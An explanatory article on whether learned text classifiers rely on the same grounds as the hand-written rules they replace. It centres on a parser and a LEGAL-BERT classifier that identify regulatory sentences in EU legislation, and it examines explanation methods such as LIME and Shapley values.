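# Does a learned text classifier follow the hand-written rules it was meant to replace? How explanation methods can test this

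## Hand-written rules, learned classifiers and what it means to follow the same rule

Text classification means labelling a piece of text, such as marking an email as spam or not spam, or a sentence of law as imposing a duty or not. Programs do this in two main ways. A rule-based parser checks the text's words and grammar against conditions that a person wrote. A learned classifier is a model that a training procedure has fitted to labelled examples, so nobody writes its conditions. Early language-processing systems relied mostly on hand-written rules, as Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) recount in *RuleChef*. The field then moved to statistical classifiers and later to large neural networks, which handle more varied phrasing but hold their decision logic in numerical weights that people find hard to audit or edit.

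An organisation that replaces hand-written rules with a learned classifier will usually compare their accuracy. Even if the two are equally accurate, the classifier may not decide on the same grounds as the rules. Explanation methods, which estimate what a model's output depended on, can help to test whether it does, provided it is clear what "the same grounds" means.

### A rule applied to one sentence

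Suppose the task is to find sentences that place a duty on someone, such as "Citizens must separate their recyclables". A keyword rule would look for "must" or "shall", but it would also catch "It shall apply from 23 November 2016", a stock formula in EU acts that regulates nobody. Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2025) therefore added grammatical conditions to their rules in *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*.

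The grammar comes from a dependency parse. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe this as a set of directed links between words, each running from a head to a dependent and labelled with a grammatical relation. Every word has exactly one head except the root, which has none, so the links form a tree. In the example, the root is "separate". "Citizens" depends on it as subject, "recyclables" as object and "must" as auxiliary, while "their" depends on "recyclables". "Must" depends on "separate", rather than the reverse, by convention. Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, takes content words as heads, as lecture slides from Georgetown University note.

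The EU parser labels a sentence as regulatory if it finds a main verb that meets two conditions: the verb is linked to the auxiliary "must" or "shall", and a path through the tree leads from it to an agent noun, meaning a noun for a person or thing that performs actions. The program accepts proper nouns as agents and looks up other nouns in ConceptNet, a public database of word relations. Here "separate" is linked to "must" and is one step along the tree from "Citizens", an agent noun, so the rule fires. The record of that decision, the rule trace, consists of the two conditions and the words that met them: "separate", "must" and "Citizens". In "It shall apply from 23 November 2016", the verb is linked to "shall", but its subject is a pronoun, and the program finds no agent there.

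The rule is hand-written, but it is applied to a tree that a neural network produces. Brandsma and colleagues take their parses from spaCy, a software library whose parser learned from examples. Such parsers train on treebanks, collections of sentences whose trees human annotators drew or corrected. One common design reads the sentence from left to right and keeps a stack of unfinished words. At each step a trained classifier picks one of three actions: put the next word on the stack, make the top word the head of the one below it, or make the lower word the head of the top one. On the recycling sentence, the parser stacks "Citizens", "must" and "separate", then attaches "must" and "Citizens" to "separate" and takes them off the stack. It then stacks "their" and "recyclables", attaches "their" to "recyclables" and attaches "recyclables" to "separate". In the basic version the parser never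 revisits a choice, so one wrong action gives a wrong tree, and a sound rule then fires or fails on the wrong word. A rule trace records the rule's conditions exactly, but not how the network arrived at the tree.

### From a pretrained language model to a classifier

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has been trained on a large body of text, typically to predict missing or following words. It converts a sentence into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that encode much about the words and their context. Developers use one of two procedures to get from a vector to a label such as "regulatory". If the language model is a function *h* and the small classifier on top of it is *g*, the prediction for a text *x* is *g*(*h*(*x*)).

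In feature extraction, the developer keeps *h* frozen, runs each labelled sentence through it once, stores the resulting vectors, and trains only *g* on the vectors and their labels. The learned classifier in the EU study works this way. Its *h* is LEGAL-BERT, a language model pretrained on English legal texts, and its *g* is XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. In fine-tuning, the developer adds an output layer, measures the error on the labelled texts, and adjusts the weights of both *h* and *g*. Liga and Palmirani, whose earlier work Brandsma and colleagues review, fine-tuned three pretrained language models on provisions of the EU's data protection regulation.

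The choice between feature extraction and fine-tuning affects which rules a classifier can learn. With feature extraction, *g* can use only the distinctions already present in the frozen vectors. If those vectors barely separate sentences whose subject is an agent from sentences whose subject is a process, no *g* will recover the parser's second condition. Fine-tuning can reshape the vectors to separate these sentences, but it can just as well reshape them around any other regularity that predicts the labels.

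### Three ways a classifier can stand to the rules

Sometimes a program uses the rules to label a large number of texts, and the classifier learns from those labels. They are called silver labels, as opposed to the gold labels that people assign. Kovács and colleagues cite Snorkel as an example, in which hand-written labelling functions supply noisy labels for a downstream classifier. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a similar arrangement and notes that the labels are exactly as good as the rules. The rules' mistakes therefore go into the training data.

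Alternatively, people label the texts for the concept the rules were meant to capture, as in the EU study. Their labels will then differ from the rules' output on some sentences. In "They must separate their recyclables", the parser finds no agent noun because "they" is a pronoun, but an annotator who knows that "they" refers to the citizens may well mark a duty.

Training minimises the average error between the classifier's prediction *f*(*x*) and the label *y*. Silver labels are the rule's own outputs, *y* = *r*(*x*), so every departure from the rule on a training text counts as an error. With human labels, training rewards the classifier for departing from the rule wherever the annotators did. A classifier trained on human labels can therefore disagree with the rule without having failed at its task, because it was not trained to copy the rule.

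The rules can also go into a prompt that a large language model reads before it labels a text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), for example, the instructions contain one rule for Yes, one for No and one for tricky cases, each at most ten words long. The model is not trained to follow the rules, and whether it applies them has to be tested. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by moving definitions between labels, so that the definition of a rally might appear under the label "march". A model that follows the written definitions should then label a rally "march".

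The open model Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the moved definitions. Mishra and colleagues tested ten rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of three political datasets. On news reports of US protests, 10.75% of the model's answers matched the moved definitions and 55.80% matched the original labels. On sentences from party platforms, the figures were 3.24% and 30.25%, and most of the other answers matched neither. Fine-tuning two models on human labels raised agreement with the original labels on every dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the moved definitions rose reliably in only one of the six model-dataset combinations, by about two points.

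The models have seven and eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the conflict is artificial. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "rally" when a definition contradicts it may still use a definition that refines it. Even so, ordinary accuracy figures would have hidden the behaviour completely. Handschuh and colleagues list a policy that exists only as sentences in a prompt among their failure patterns, because nothing can test it and readers cannot tell from an answer which sentence the model followed. The experiment by Mishra and colleagues partly addresses this problem, since it tests the policy over many answers, though it cannot trace any single answer to the sentence behind it.

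### Four senses of "the same rule"

In the weakest sense, two systems follow the same rule if they give the same labels on the test data. But they can do this while relying on different features. Suppose a test set has 100 sentences, all containing "must", in which agent nouns and action verbs always occur together. If a simplified parser checks only for an agent noun and a learned classifier checks only for an action verb, they will give the same label to every sentence.

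| Agent noun? | Action verb? | Sentences in the test set | Parser's label | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 60 | regulatory | regulatory |
| no | no | 40 | not regulatory | not regulatory |
| yes | no | 0 | regulatory | not regulatory |
| no | yes | 0 | not regulatory | regulatory |

The two agree on all 100 sentences but would disagree on every sentence of the mixed kinds, such as "The container must separate glass from paper". Two more rules fit the test set equally well: "agent noun and action verb", and "agent noun or action verb". With *k* yes-or-no features there are 2^*k* combinations, and if the test set covers *m* of them, 2^(2^*k* − *m*) different rules agree on all of it. That gives four rules here, and 4,096 with five features and 20 of the 32 combinations covered. Silver labels do not remove the problem, because all of these rules fit a training set with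 the same gap equally well. A random sample may not include the missing combinations either. If mixed sentences make up one in a hundred of all texts, a test set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

A stronger sense of following the same rule requires the same labels on every possible input, which computer scientists call functional or extensional equivalence. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, note that comparing all the outputs can establish equivalence over a finite set of inputs, but no general procedure can decide it for arbitrary programs over an infinite set. Even the finite comparison is impractical for text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces yields about 6 × 10^44 sequences of length ten.

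Two systems can give the same labels while relying on different features. If they agreed on every possible string of words, changing a word would have the same effect on both labels. In practice, though, "every possible input" means every text that can arise, and in those texts two features may always occur together. If an office prints a certain code at the top of all its regulations and on nothing else, a rule that reads the code and a rule that reads the body will agree on everything the office issues. Matching labels can also hide different scores. A classifier that puts the probability of "regulatory" at 0.51 and one that puts it at 0.99 give the same label, possibly because of different words. Nor do shared features guarantee shared labels, since the "and" rule and the "or" rule above use the same two features but differ on all the mixed sentences. Following the same rule, in the sense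 worth testing, therefore means giving the same labels based on the same features.

In the strongest sense, two systems follow the same rule when they go through the same internal steps. Sohail and Ali give two short programs that return 181 for any input. One searches for the largest whole number whose square is seven less than a power of two, and the other just returns 181. Neural networks can also produce the same output through different internal computations. A two-layer linear network computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *A*, changes the values in the hidden layer but not the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) traces a random walk through such solutions, in which the internal representation drifts while the output stays the same.

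Input-output tests can miss differences in how two systems produce the same behavior. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a network with feedback loops and a simple one-way chain that respond to inputs identically at a fixed delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

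It makes sense to ask whether a parser and a neural network follow the same steps only at a chosen level of description, because no one expects LEGAL-BERT to look words up in ConceptNet. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a network's circuits and representations from people's interpretations of them, and defines equivalence for the interpretations. At the level of interpretations, one can ask whether the network computes an intermediate value for "this verb has an agent as its subject", and whether its output depends on that value as the parser's does.

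### Kinds of explanation, and faithfulness

An attribution gives each word of a text a score that estimates how much the word contributed to the prediction. High scores for "Citizens", "must" and "separate" would match the rule trace for the recycling sentence, but they would not show how the classifier combines the words. The scores can be much the same for a classifier that requires all three words together and for one that adds up a contribution from each.

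Local rules partly fill that gap. The best-known method, Anchors, looks for a short list of words in the text that, when kept, leave the prediction unchanged with at least a chosen probability as the rest of the text is altered. Among the lists that meet this threshold, it prefers the one that applies to the most texts. The result reads like a hand-written condition ("if 'Citizens' and 'must' are present, then regulatory"), but it is derived from a single prediction, and the classifier may treat other sentences quite differently.

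Extracted global rules describe the classifier as a whole. A program collects the classifier's predictions on many texts and fits a readable rule set to them. RuleChef, for instance, can have a language model write rules from another model's observed inputs and outputs. The usual measure of these rules is fidelity, the share of the classifier's predictions that they reproduce. Fidelity measures agreement on a sample of texts, so, as in the two-feature example, an extracted rule about agent nouns can reproduce every prediction of a classifier that uses verbs.

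Interventions change a classifier's input or its internal activations and measure the effect on the output. The simplest ones edit only part of the text, for example by replacing "Citizens" with "Containers". In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of selected components with those from a second input, and checks whether the output changes to the one the second input should produce. If it does so reliably, those components carry the relevant information. He et al. applied this method to 30 small networks trained to track whether a sequence holds an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

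An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model relied on. (Some authors call this "fidelity", which is easily confused with the measure for extracted rules.) In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) distinguish faithfulness from whether people find an explanation useful. The two goals conflict, because people want one or two causes and a network may have drawn on a great many. An attribution that highlights "Citizens" and "must" will look right to a lawyer because it matches the rule, even if the classifier relied on something else. Researchers check faithfulness by running a method on a model simple enough to read directly, such as a logistic regression, or by comparing the method's output with random explanations. For word scores, though, Madsen and colleagues find little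 consensus on how to measure it. Comparing the parser with the network therefore means comparing a record of the conditions the program checked with an estimate of the network's reasons.

### Why the grounds matter

An auditor who has read the parser's rules knows why it will give any future sentence a particular label, unless the parse is wrong. That knowledge applies to a learned classifier only if the classifier relies on the same features. Kovács and colleagues argue that a prediction cannot be certified in fields such as medicine, law and finance unless it can be traced to an explicit pattern. Some regulated industries are less strict. Madsen and colleagues cite banking, where assessors examine models after developers have built them. Explanations computed after training can be used in that process if they are faithful.

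Kovács and colleagues say the main problem with hand-written rules is the labour of writing and updating them, not their accuracy. But a single correction is easy. When the parser misses a new kind of agent, a maintainer adds one entry to the dictionary and can list the sentences this affects. Making the same correction to a learned classifier takes new labelled examples and another round of training, whose side effects on other sentences are hard to predict. The experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests that if the definition of the concept changes, it can be hard to get fine-tuned models to stop using the old labels.

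Legal accountability makes it more important that the stated reason for a decision is correct, as well as the label. Madsen and colleagues call accountability perhaps the main reason for explaining models, and in 2021 they pointed to the "right to explanation" associated with the EU's data protection law. If an office keeps citing the agent-noun rule for decisions that a classifier now bases on action verbs, it gives a false reason even when the label is correct.

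If the classifier and the parser label sentences on different grounds, their labels can differ on new text. Sentences like the one about the container may be absent from ten years of tax law but common in the first regulation on household machines. A classifier that matched the parser on every test sentence would then repeatedly mislabel them, and nobody could have predicted this from its earlier accuracy figure.

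## A parser and a neural classifier compared on EU legislation

Researchers who want to know whether EU law has become denser or stricter need to count the sentences that place a duty on somebody. About 180,000 EU legal acts from 1952 to 2023 are available in English, too many for people to read. Brandsma and colleagues therefore wrote the parser described above to find these sentences, trained a classifier for the same task, and compared the two.

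### What counts as a regulatory sentence

The team took its definition of a regulatory sentence from the Institutional Grammar Tool, a framework that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom developed for analysing statements about institutions and their rules. It divides a statement into an attribute (the actor it applies to), a deontic ("must" or "shall"), an aim (the action), a condition, and an "or else" (the sanction). "Citizens must separate their recyclables before disposing of trash, or else face a fine" has all five. EU drafters often spread these parts over several sentences, so Brandsma and colleagues call a sentence regulatory if it contains the first three and names the actor with an agent noun.

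This definition excludes some sentences that a lawyer would call binding. DIANNA's *Interpreting the sentence classification of legal texts using LIME*, a worked example for the explanation software used in the study, includes a sentence under which the purchase or import of Syrian crude oil "shall be prohibited". The sentence is labelled non-regulatory because it names nobody who must stop trading. The definition also excludes follow-on sentences such as "This must be done by them under the following conditions", which would inflate the total because they only add terms to a duty that an earlier sentence has already imposed.

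### Building the parser

The team extracted the articles of each act, split them into sentences, and kept only the ones containing "shall" or "must", which left about 600,000. Two of the authors, a scholar of public administration and a political scientist, labelled a random 100 of these. The team then studied the parse trees of those 100 sentences by hand, looking for patterns that marked the regulatory ones.

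The parser's two conditions, the link to "shall" or "must" and the path to an agent noun, came from this work. In an active sentence, the program starts searching for the path backwards from the verb, towards the subject. In a passive sentence, it starts searching forwards. If a noun is not a proper noun, the program checks whether ConceptNet lists it as a kind of "agent", as it does "man".

The conditions gave the right label for 88 of the 100 sentences. The team had derived the conditions from those same sentences, so this figure measures how well they fit known cases. On the later test set, accuracy was 80%.

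One of the parser's mistakes shows that a rule trace can name the wrong party. In an act on pilot licences, "the privileges of the holder shall be limited by the competent authority" to certain kinds of flying. The rule applies to the holder. The parser recognises a passive sentence, searches forwards for the actor and finds "the competent authority". Because that phrase is missing from ConceptNet, the parser labels the sentence non-regulatory. If ConceptNet had contained it, the label would have been right but the actor wrong. The parser's script writes the actor it found in a column next to each label. According to the code's documentation, Nature of EU Rules' *regulatory-statement-classification*, nobody has measured the accuracy of that column, and it is probably lower than that of the labels.

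### Training the classifier

The team needed many more labelled sentences for the classifier. It divided the corpus into 1,040 groups, one for each combination of 52 years and 20 policy areas, and drew seven sentences at random from each. Six groups had too few sentences, so the sample contained about 7,200. This design gives a rarely regulated policy area as much weight as a heavily regulated one such as agriculture, so accuracy on the sample may differ from accuracy across all EU law.

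It is also somewhat unclear which years the sample covers. Brandsma and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that they sampled mainly from 2000 onwards because scanning errors had garbled many acts from before 1990. This conflicts with the account of drawing about equally from every year between 1971 and 2022, which would put more than half of the sample before 2000. If the sample does come mainly from 2000 onwards, the test figures provide little evidence about older acts.

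The same two scholars each labelled half the sentences and conferred on only a few. Each sentence received one judgement, so their rate of agreement cannot be measured. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) offers a rough comparison, though its annotators highlighted passages rather than labelling whole sentences. Three trained law students independently marked obligations in 200 provisions of EU regulations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. It rose to 0.73 after they reconsidered the passages on which they differed. This suggests that careful human readers also disagree about duties in EU law.

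The team used 80% of the labelled sentences for training. It tried an XGBoost classifier on top of each of three frozen language models. Accuracy was 0.84 with LEGAL-BERT, 0.82 with the general-purpose BERT, and 0.83 with InLegalBERT, which had further training on Indian legal documents. Pretraining on legal text therefore made little difference.

The Nature of EU Rules project's data record, *Reproducibility data for a study of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, describes the LEGAL-BERT classifier as "fine-tuned". But the paper describes feature extraction, and the code that DIANNA published for the InLegalBERT version leaves the language model's weights unchanged. That code averages the vectors of all the word pieces in a sentence into a single vector, which XGBoost classifies. XGBoost therefore has no separate entry for the subject of the sentence and can use only the information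 about it that remains in the average.

### Accuracy and typical errors

The test set has 1,451 sentences. In the table, precision is the share of a system's "regulatory" labels that match the human label, and recall is the share of sentences in a class that the system labels correctly.

| | Accuracy | Precision, regulatory | Recall, regulatory | Recall, non-regulatory | Alpha with human labels |
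|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| LEGAL-BERT classifier | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Brandsma and colleagues do not report what share of the sentences is regulatory, but the table allows an estimate. If that share is π, *R* is the recall for regulatory sentences, and *F* is the share of non-regulatory sentences that a system wrongly labels regulatory, then precision equals *R*π / (*R*π + *F*(1 − π)). Solving for π gives about 41% from the classifier's figures and about 49% from the parser's. The two should match, because the paper states that both systems ran on the same test set, and rounding to two decimals cannot explain the difference. Either some figure in the table is wrong or the two rows come from different sets of sentences. Anyone could check which with the published results file, which contains both systems' labels and the human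 labels for every test sentence. A program that always answered "non-regulatory" would be right about 51% or 59% of the time, depending on the estimate, and both systems do much better.

The alpha between the two systems was 0.58, and they gave different labels to roughly one sentence in five. The parser agreed with the classifier about as well as it agreed with the human annotators.

In most of the regulatory sentences that the classifier caught and the parser missed, the parser could not identify the actor. Some use a pronoun, as in "It shall inform the Council of any difficulties". Others use an abbreviation, such as ISSB for the International Sustainability Standards Board. spaCy tags "UK" and "EU" as proper nouns but not "ISSB", which is also missing from ConceptNet.

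In the pronoun cases, the human labels also differ from the written definition. The definition requires an agent noun, and "it" is not one, but the annotators marked such sentences as regulatory when they could tell whom the pronoun referred to. The parser applied the written definition to these sentences, so its answers counted as errors.

The classifier's characteristic error is the opposite one, labelling a non-regulatory sentence as regulatory. It does this with "The data exchange shall comply with the FLUX Vessel Position Implementation Document", although a data exchange is a process and cannot bear a duty. The parser classifies the sentence correctly because it finds no agent noun. Brandsma and colleagues count just over ten such cases, or about 1% of the test set. At 84% accuracy the classifier made around 230 errors, so this type accounts for perhaps one in twenty, and the paper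 does not describe the rest.

The paper proposes combining the systems so that the parser decides whenever it finds an actor and the classifier handles the other sentences, but it does not test this. The combination should recover many of the sentences with pronouns and abbreviations. It would not bring the hoped-for correction of the data-exchange errors, because the parser finds no actor in those sentences and the classifier mislabels them.

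The project used the parser to count regulation across the EU. Van Hal reports in *Investigating drivers of the EU rule stock* (2025) that the parser labelled 297,188 of 692,078 sentences as regulatory, and notes that the classifier was more likely to overestimate the number. On the test figures, however, the classifier's count is nearly correct, while the parser's is about a fifth too low. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of sentences labelled regulatory to sentences that are regulatory, which is 0.99 for the classifier and 0.81 for the parser. The classifier raises more false alarms than the parser, but they almost exactly offset the regulatory sentences it misses.

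### Why the labels might differ

Brandsma and colleagues take the alpha of 0.58 as confirmation that the classifier "is not purely learning the rules" in the parser. The two systems do compute different functions, but the classifier was trained on human labels, not on the parser's output. Even if it had perfectly learned the rule "a named actor must do something", it would still disagree with the parser about the ISSB.

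Training this kind of classifier on the parser's own labels would be a fairer test of whether it can learn the rules. Those labels already exist, since the project has run the parser on all its extracted sentences. If the resulting classifier still disagreed with the parser on held-out sentences, the human labels could not be the cause.

Some of the disagreement may also come from spaCy, whose neural network produces the parse trees and decides which words are proper nouns. Its mistakes can change the parser's label even where the rule is sound. The study lists examples of missed actors but does not count how many of the parser's errors come from the tree, the dictionary or the rule's conditions. Without that count, the alpha of 0.58 can't show how closely the classifier agrees with the rule alone, because it also reflects the dictionary and spaCy's network.

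### The words that influenced the classifier

To find out what the classifier had learned, the team used LIME, one of several explanation methods in the software library DIANNA (Deep Insight And Neural Network Analysis). LIME deletes random words from a sentence, measures how the prediction changes and estimates a score for each word. The team preferred it because a score of zero clearly means that the word had no influence.

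They drew 300 sentences at random from the test set, since analysing all of it would have taken too much computing time. They kept only the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly, which at 84% accuracy would be about 250. For each sentence they took the three words with the highest scores. They then counted how often each word reached the top three, leaving out words that did so fewer than five times.

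For regulatory sentences, this produced a list of 25 words, 15 of them verbs expressing the aim of a rule. The list for non-regulatory sentences had no such verbs, and its words mostly expressed context and preconditions. Its second most frequent word was "following", which the authors connect with amendments. The phrase "replaced by the following" occurs in 275 of the 7,200 labelled sentences, and amendments do not count as regulatory under the definition.

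The verbs are suggestive, but they do not show whether the classifier relies on the same features as the parser. The parser also needs a main verb, so "separate" belongs in its rule trace for the recycling sentence. However, it accepts any verb. "Apply" in "It shall apply from 23 November 2016" meets its first condition just as well as "inform" does, and the parser distinguishes the two kinds of sentence by the actor. A classifier that favours particular verbs works differently but will often give the same result, because a verb like "inform" nearly always has a person or an institution as its subject.

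One would expect such a classifier to make the data-exchange error, because "comply" usually goes with an actor and in that sentence it does not. One could test this by looking at the word scores in sentences where the verb suggests an actor but the subject is a process. But the classifier mislabels many of these, and the team discarded every mislabelled sentence before compiling its lists. The analysis therefore left out the cases most likely to show whether the classifier was responding to the verb or to the actor.

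The lists also mix influence with frequency. A common verb has more chances to reach the top three than a rare one, even if the rare verb has a stronger effect whenever it appears. Dividing each word's count by the number of sentences containing it would have separated influence from frequency. The scores also apply only to single words, so Brandsma and colleagues propose deleting whole phrases in future work.

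The team also found that the influential words came, on average, 8.1% of the way through the sentence in both classes, so their position does not distinguish the two. In a regulatory sentence of average length, that is about the eighteenth character, roughly where "shall" and the main verb appear in a sentence beginning "Member States shall inform".

In the explanation sample, non-regulatory sentences were longer than regulatory ones, with means of 441 and 217 characters and medians of 246 and 166. The authors suggest that the classifier may have picked up length as a cue. However, they found no significant difference in mean or median length between the classes in the training data, only a wider spread among non-regulatory sentences.

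The discrepancy may arise because the sample includes only correct predictions. If the classifier tended to label long sentences non-regulatory and short ones regulatory, it would often mislabel short non-regulatory sentences, and the correctly labelled ones would be longer than average. The figures are compatible with this explanation, but they describe the sentences in the sample, not the effect of length on the prediction. A first check would be to compare the lengths of correctly and incorrectly labelled sentences. A better test would be to lengthen a sentence without changing the duty in it and see whether the label changes. The published InLegalBERT code limits any such effect because it cuts each sentence to its first 512 characters. If the LEGAL-BERT version did the same, the classifier would receive identical input from a 600-character sentence and a 2,000-character sentence that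 shared their first 512 characters.

### A condition that the data could not teach

Every sentence in the study contained "shall" or "must", because the team removed all the others before labelling. Part of the parser's first condition is that a sentence contains one of these words, and this was true of every sentence in the training data.

Every training and test sentence contains "shall" or "must", so the presence of these words cannot help the classifier to predict a label. Any rule it might learn, such as "the sentence names an actor", gives the same labels on this data with or without the added requirement "and it contains 'shall' or 'must'". Neither training nor testing can therefore distinguish the two versions. The parser will reject "Citizens separate their recyclables" because the sentence has no deontic word. It is unknown whether the classifier would also reject it, and the classifier's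 accuracy of 0.84 does not help to answer this.

The filter removed only part of the first condition, because the parser also requires the deontic word to belong to the right verb. In "Where operators export waste, this Article shall apply", the parser has to link "shall" to "apply", not "export". Sentences in the training data vary in whether they meet this requirement, so the classifier could have learned something about it.

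What the classifier failed to learn does no harm as long as the project applies the same filter before classifying. It would matter on unfiltered text, where duties can also take the form "is required to" and most sentences may contain no duty. The filter also affects the comparison between the systems. On unfiltered text, the parser would reject every sentence without "shall" or "must", and the alpha could be higher or lower than 0.58, depending on whether the classifier rejected those sentences too.

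DIANNA's worked example may seem to count against this, because it gives "shall" the highest score of any word. The example applies LIME to the InLegalBERT version's classification of a sentence in which "the relevant Member State shall inform" the others about certain authorisations. "Shall" scores 0.17 and "inform" scores 0.14. According to the accompanying commentary, this is sensible because a regulatory sentence must contain a deontic word.

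But the classifier had no training examples to learn that from. When LIME deletes "shall", it creates a sentence unlike any in the training set. The prediction may shift simply because XGBoost was not trained on the language model's vectors for such sentences. The vector for "shall" also carries information about the words around it, and deleting the word removes that information from the average. A high score therefore shows that deleting "shall" changes the output, but not that the classifier learned to require it.

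### The comparison of reasons that the study left undone

Brandsma and colleagues ran LIME only on the classifier. For the parser's labels on the same 300 sentences, they produced neither word scores nor a record of the conditions and the words that met them. Their study therefore compares the two systems' labels and describes the words that influenced the classifier, but it does not compare the reasons for the two systems' labels sentence by sentence.

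Much of the material for such a comparison exists. The parser's script records the actor it found, and the results file holds both systems' labels for each test sentence. Nature of EU Rules notes that the labelled data include columns, unused in the study, that identify the actor who bears the duty in each sentence. With these, one could check how often the parser and the annotators pick out the same actor, and whether the words for that actor score highly in the classifier's explanation.

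DIANNA's example sentence illustrates what such a check might find. The actor under the duty is "The relevant Member State". The classifier labelled the sentence correctly, but in its explanation "Member" (0.07) and "State" (0.08) score lower than the full stop at the end of the sentence (0.12) and "States" (0.13), which comes from the phrase for the countries that receive the information. The commentary speculates that the classifier may have learned to treat "States of" as part of an actor's name, as in "United States of America".

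## Putting the parser's reasons and the network's reasons on one scale

To compare the parser's rule traces with the classifier's word scores, a researcher must first put them in the same form. One way is to turn the rule trace into a set of words and check whether those words score highly in the classifier's explanation. Another is to ignore the trace and run the same explanation method on both systems, which produces two lists of word scores.

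### Checking the classifier's scores against the rule trace

For the recycling sentence, the match is complete if "Citizens", "must" and "separate" have the three highest scores in the classifier's explanation. The comparison takes little work, because a parser can record its trace as it runs and the researcher has to explain only the classifier.

The researcher still has to decide which words belong in the set. Brandsma and colleagues discuss the sentence "Recyclables must be separated by authorized operators". The path from the verb to the agent noun runs through "by", and the adjective "authorized" modifies the noun. The set could have three words ("must", "separated" and "operators"), four with "by", or five with "authorized" as well. A classifier that gives "authorized" a high score would look right only if the set includes that word, so the researcher should choose the set before looking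 at any scores.

A larger limitation is that the parser's trace provides a set of words only when the rule fires. The parser rejects "It shall apply from 23 November 2016" because it finds no agent, and no word in the sentence corresponds to that reason. The trace therefore provides no words to compare with the network's reasons when the parser labels a sentence non-regulatory, as it does for about 57% of its output on the EU project's full collection.

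### Running one explainer on both systems

The parser takes a text and returns a label, so a method that alters the text and records the output can treat the parser like any other classifier. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), accepts either a probability or a yes-or-no output, so it can use the parser's labels coded as 1 and 0.

Researchers need to use the same explanation method for the parser and the classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of word-score and similar methods, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If a researcher explained the parser with one method and the classifier with another, low agreement could come from the methods alone. The survey attributes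 many disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely notice, such as what replaces a removed word and which altered texts count as close to the original. Those choices also have to be the same for both systems.

### Five methods on one sentence

Take the sentence "Operators and importers shall keep records" and a simplified rule that ignores grammar. The rule labels a text regulatory if it contains a deontic word, a verb and at least one of two agent nouns. Let *D*, *V*, *A*₁ and *A*₂ stand for "shall", "keep", "Operators" and "importers", each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. The rule is then

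*f* = *D* · *V* · (*A*₁ + *A*₂ − *A*₁*A*₂).

When all four words are present, *f* = 1. "And" and "records" have no effect. Because we know the rule, we know the right answer is that the label depends on "shall", "keep" and the presence of at least one agent.

**Leave-one-out deletion** removes one word at a time and takes the drop in output as that word's score. It needs only one query per word, plus one for the full sentence. Removing "shall" or "keep" drops the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. Removing either "Operators" or "importers" leaves the other agent noun in place and the rule still fires, so both score 0. Anyone who saw just these scores would conclude that the rule checks only for a deontic word and a verb, when it also requires an agent.

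**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a common standard for word scores under the name SHAP. The idea is to build the sentence up from nothing, adding its words in every possible order, and to average what each word adds to the output at the moment it arrives. For a text with *n* words, the score of word *i* is

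φ*ᵢ* = Σ*ₛ* [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every subset *S* of the other words. In the example, "Operators" changes the output only if "shall" and "keep" have already arrived and "importers" has not. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders of the four words, so "Operators" scores 1/12, as does "importers". The other 10/12 goes to "shall" and "keep", which play identical parts and get 5/12 each.

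Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the scores and a base value sum to the model's output. Second, absent features score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's score does not fall. Calculating the values exactly for a 20-word sentence requires evaluating about a million subsets of its words. Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, can use a sample of these subsets and fits a weighted regression to the outputs.

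**LIME**, the method that the EU team used, fits a regression too, with different weights. It takes the system's outputs *yᵢ* on its randomly shortened copies of the text (5,000 by default) and looks for the scores β that minimise

Σ*ᵢ* π*ᵢ* ( *yᵢ* − β₀ − Σ*ⱼ* β*ⱼzᵢⱼ* )²,

where *zᵢⱼ* is 1 if copy *i* still contains word *j*. The software adds a small penalty on large scores. The weight π*ᵢ* makes copies close to the original count for more. At the default setting, a copy that has lost half its words counts about half as much as the full text, and one that has lost nine-tenths counts about 2% as much.

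Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, calculated the values that LIME's scores approach as the number of copies grows. For a rule that requires *p* particular words, when the text is long and all copies count equally, their result simplifies to a score of about 6/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)) for each required word and close to zero for every other word. They also show that when a model is a sum of parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores. The example rule is *DVA*₁ + *DVA*₂ − *DVA*₁*A*₂, so "shall" and "keep" each get 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and each agent noun gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. These scores are close to the Shapley values.

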